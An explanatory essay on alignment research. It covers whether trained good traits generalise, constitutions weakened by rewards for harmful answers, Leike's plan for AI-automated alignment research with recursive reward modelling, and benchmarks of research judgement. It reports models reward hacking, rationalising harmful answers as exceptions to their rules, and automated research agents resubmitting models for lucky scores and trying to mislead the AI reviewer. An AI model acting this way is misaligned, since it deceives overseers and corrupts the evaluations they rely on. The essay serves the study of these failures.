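### Whether good behaviour spreads too

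Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether training can spread good conduct the way it spreads bad conduct. They listed 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about serious risks. A language model then wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for a good answer to each. In one conversation, a user wants a last-minute software update to 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances and explains how to stop and reverse a small trial.

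The team replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computation on the normal mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

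A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. In the opposite experiment, a model whose extra training excluded health and science still improved on health tests. Neither result is easy to explain as a habit tied to one subject.

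The researchers also tested simpler explanations. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. So the improvement came from the reward, not merely from the subject matter. The trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests instead of 13.2% and 2.7% of everyday chats instead of 1.5%. But among cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Its scores in science, mathematics and programming didn't fall.

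The model trained on beneficial traits also kept more of its good behaviour under later harmful training. The team trained both this model and one that had not been through reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On a general misalignment test, the score of the model without reinforcement learning fell by 0.36, while the other model's fell by only 0.08. This comparison doesn't establish that the beneficial traits were responsible, because any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

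These results are the best evidence here that rewards can teach a model something close to the reasons behind them. But they don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that had learned that graders reward honesty and caution would also improve on most of these tests. To reduce this concern, Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 tests based on real user data, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The researchers accept that awareness of being tested may still have contributed.

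### When a later reward pulls the other way

Developers rarely train a model on good conduct alone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught a 20-billion-parameter open model a written constitution requiring it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, while the models with a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The constitution did change the models' reasoning. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The original model argued this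 way in 34% of its harmful answers.

In the other experiment, the models trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. But the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments, so some of the effect of their earlier training remained.

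Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave no reason for their rules with one that derived them from a deeper value, and found that the reasons made little difference to how well the rules held up. The deeper value was artificial (that the rules served American interests), so a more natural justification might work better. But the arguments about small weapons suggest that a model can still know a rule and use that knowledge to find exceptions.

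### From learning preferences to acting on them

Even if a capable model learns human preferences easily, the claim that it will act on them needs separate evidence, because a reward-seeker also has to learn preferences to please its grader. Ease of learning can make a model better both at serving people and at seeking approval, so it gives no reason to expect one aim over the other.

A model that seeks reward and one with good intentions may rarely behave differently while a competent grader checks their work. The difference matters most where nobody can check the work or where the grader rewards the wrong thing. More accurate reward models would help, because each mistake they avoid is one fewer case where seeking reward scores better than acting on good intentions. But their accuracy can't determine what a model does when there is no grader.

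The results from OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest an experiment that would give better evidence. Researchers could take the model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits and give one copy documents in which graders reward honesty, and another copy documents in which graders reward finishing the task by any means. If both copies kept their promises equally often, the training would have taught something more robust than approval-seeking. If the second copy broke its promises as often as the late o3 checkpoint, much of the improvement on those 53 tests would depend on what the model predicted its graders would reward.

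## Whether easier evaluation lets AI do alignment research

Experiments like that one take a lot of skilled work, and few people are trained to do it. Leike's plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is to have AI systems do most alignment research while people check the results. Developers would only need to build a system that could make more progress on alignment than they can, instead of solving alignment for every future system themselves.

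Leike expects such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose agent. It could work without internet access or long-term memory, and it wouldn't need to know much about biology or human society. It could also be slow and expensive, since it wouldn't compete with other products. It wouldn't have to be fully trustworthy, because people would discard any work they couldn't check rigorously. But the checking has to be good, because this research would shape the next generation of AI systems, and a misaligned system could use that influence to gain power.

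### Recursive reward modelling

Some of the research will be too difficult for people to judge unaided. Leike proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. For example, these systems could help people judge a long AI-written report on a training method meant to stop models from lying.

1. People divide the review into smaller jobs. One is to check whether any of the test questions were also in the training data.
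2. They train an assistant for that job. If it reports that 40 test questions appear in a training file, a person can open the file and look. These judgements train a reward model, and the assistant trains against it.
3. Reviewers use this assistant, and others like it, to compare whole reports.
4. Their comparisons train a second reward model, and the system that writes the reports trains against that.
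5. The improved system helps people with a harder job, such as judging a plan for several years of research.

People can check each assistant's work separately, so every judgement should trace back to something a person could assess. Leike doesn't think this can continue forever, but it only has to go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. Each level adds a learned score that a policy can exploit, so overoptimisation can occur at any level.

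Leike's early evidence was encouraging. People found 50% more flaws when a model wrote critiques for them, even though the model was no better than people at the task. His team also compared how well models could detect flaws in their own answers with how well they pointed them out. A large gap would have meant that the models could detect flaws they weren't pointing out. The gap was surprisingly small, though it didn't shrink as models got larger.

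The method fails when a system reaches correct conclusions that it can't explain. In one of Leike's examples, a system predicts accurately how drugs affect the body but can't say why. Reviewers with equally capable assistants couldn't tell whether a new drug was safe without testing it on people, and even a trial would miss side effects that took many years to appear. In research, reviewers could reject any work that relied on unexplained conclusions, but they would lose some good work.

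### Would human research be in trouble too?

Leike argues that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to do, a human researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it independently. Anyone who thinks human researchers can recognise each other's good work should therefore expect them to recognise an AI system's good work too.

But reviewers rely on the author's good faith as well as their own judgement. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and reviewers always notice nine of them. They miss 10% of the flawed papers that honest colleagues submit. A system trained on the reviewers' approval gets no reward for papers with the nine kinds they notice and full reward for papers with the tenth, so in time all its flawed papers may have the tenth kind and be accepted, even if it never intended to deceive anyone. If half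 of all submissions are flawed and reviewers accept every sound one, the share of accepted papers that are sound then falls from 91% to 50%, although the reviewers are no worse than before.

Human research could therefore be reasonably sound while AI research that looked just as good was not. Leike thinks even work designed to deceive might be easier to judge than to produce. A longer review would help, and if reviewers had a month, reran the experiments and used a rival AI system to look for mistakes, doing the research properly might become easier than faking it. Nobody has measured how thorough the review would need to be.

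### Research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), mentioned earlier, tested AI researchers on ten alignment failures where progress could be checked mostly by a score. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, trying to improve models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

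The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how far the method had moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one, as a percentage of the gap between them. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages, so an agent had to improve the model on every test to score above 0%. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

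The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents outperformed the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't equal, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

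In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This resembles Leike's idea of an AI system helping to align its successor. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for.

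The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans, for instance by working out how to defend training data that imitated a test. None of those eight attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The evaluation had safeguards besides the reviewer, since the agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one of the tests existed.

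Research that can be scored still requires judgement. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression, and the metrics often didn't capture the intent of the task.

### Research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals before anyone carries them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

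Scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 models' results could be explained by guessing, and the lowest agreed about 41% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even a score of 41% doesn't show that a model's taste is the opposite of the experts'. Fable 5's result could also be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is between 40% and 50%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

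Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the researchers' rubric in their instructions warned against this. When both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

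The human results are a bigger problem for Leike's plan. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. Leike cited the agreement between NeurIPS committees as evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce. He suggested that chance-level agreement would have counted against automating alignment research, and by that standard the 53% does.

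This isn't decisive evidence, though. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, whereas Leike estimated three hours for a NeurIPS review. The proposals also came from one model and had passed several rounds of selection for quality, so many of them may have been about equally good. Proposals also contain no results to check. The most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about how experiments and future AI systems would turn out, and running the experiments would resolve some of those disagreements.

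The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the experts were right. Anthropic explains that the tasks are so hard to verify that human judgement has to serve as the correct answer. A low score could therefore come from a model with better judgement than the experts or from one with no judgement at all.

### Why the results are compatible

The agents in the first study could succeed without being good at judging ideas. Suppose 2% of the methods an agent thinks of would work well. If it tries 150 of them and measures each one, there is a 95% chance that at least one works. If it has to choose one without testing any, and its judgement is no better than chance, it succeeds 2% of the time. A reliable score can therefore make up for poor judgement, as long as each attempt takes few resources.

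Models can also show good judgement when they see results as they work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate agent wrote the code. *TasteVal* estimated that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. But every attempt had a measurable final score. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead had models propose research from papers available in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

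This difference affects whether alignment can keep pace with capability, because much of capability research can be scored. AI companies are automating more and more of these tasks, as frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. Some safety tasks can be scored too, but people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and it's hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

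Leike anticipated the objection that automating alignment research would speed up capability research too. He replied that companies will automate capability research anyway, and that once AI does both kinds of work, companies can move computing power to alignment whenever it falls behind. That helps only if more computing power produces better alignment research. It clearly did in the study of ten failures, where an attempt took half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, which get quicker feedback.

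### Relying on judgement where nothing can be measured

A learned judge is most useful when an experiment will soon reveal its mistakes. If a model ranks 100 proposals badly and researchers test the top ten, they lose some time and money. But if it wrongly judges a new system safe to deploy, the first evidence of the mistake may be an accident. Training a reward model on expert preferences wouldn't solve this problem, because the experts' choices would be the only standard for checking the model.

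*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Part of the reason, according to the paper, is that errors in different studies may have a common cause, because the AI systems doing the research share training data and parameters, the studies share assumptions and methods, and human researchers share biases.

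Suppose a safety assessment relies on five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous trait. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of that 20% comes from a mistaken assumption that affects every test at once, all five will miss it in one case in ten. Someone who reviewed the tests separately could judge each one's reliability correctly and still underestimate the overall risk by a factor of about 300.

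Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests using AI first for research that produces clear experimental results, including research on better ways to evaluate everything else. Leike proposes, for example, that researchers insert flaws into a model's work and measure how many of them reviewers find, with and without AI help. Agents could then try hundreds of ways to improve that score, as they did with the ten failures. But researchers can insert only the kinds of flaw they already know about, and a system trained to win approval would be rewarded for the kinds they don't.
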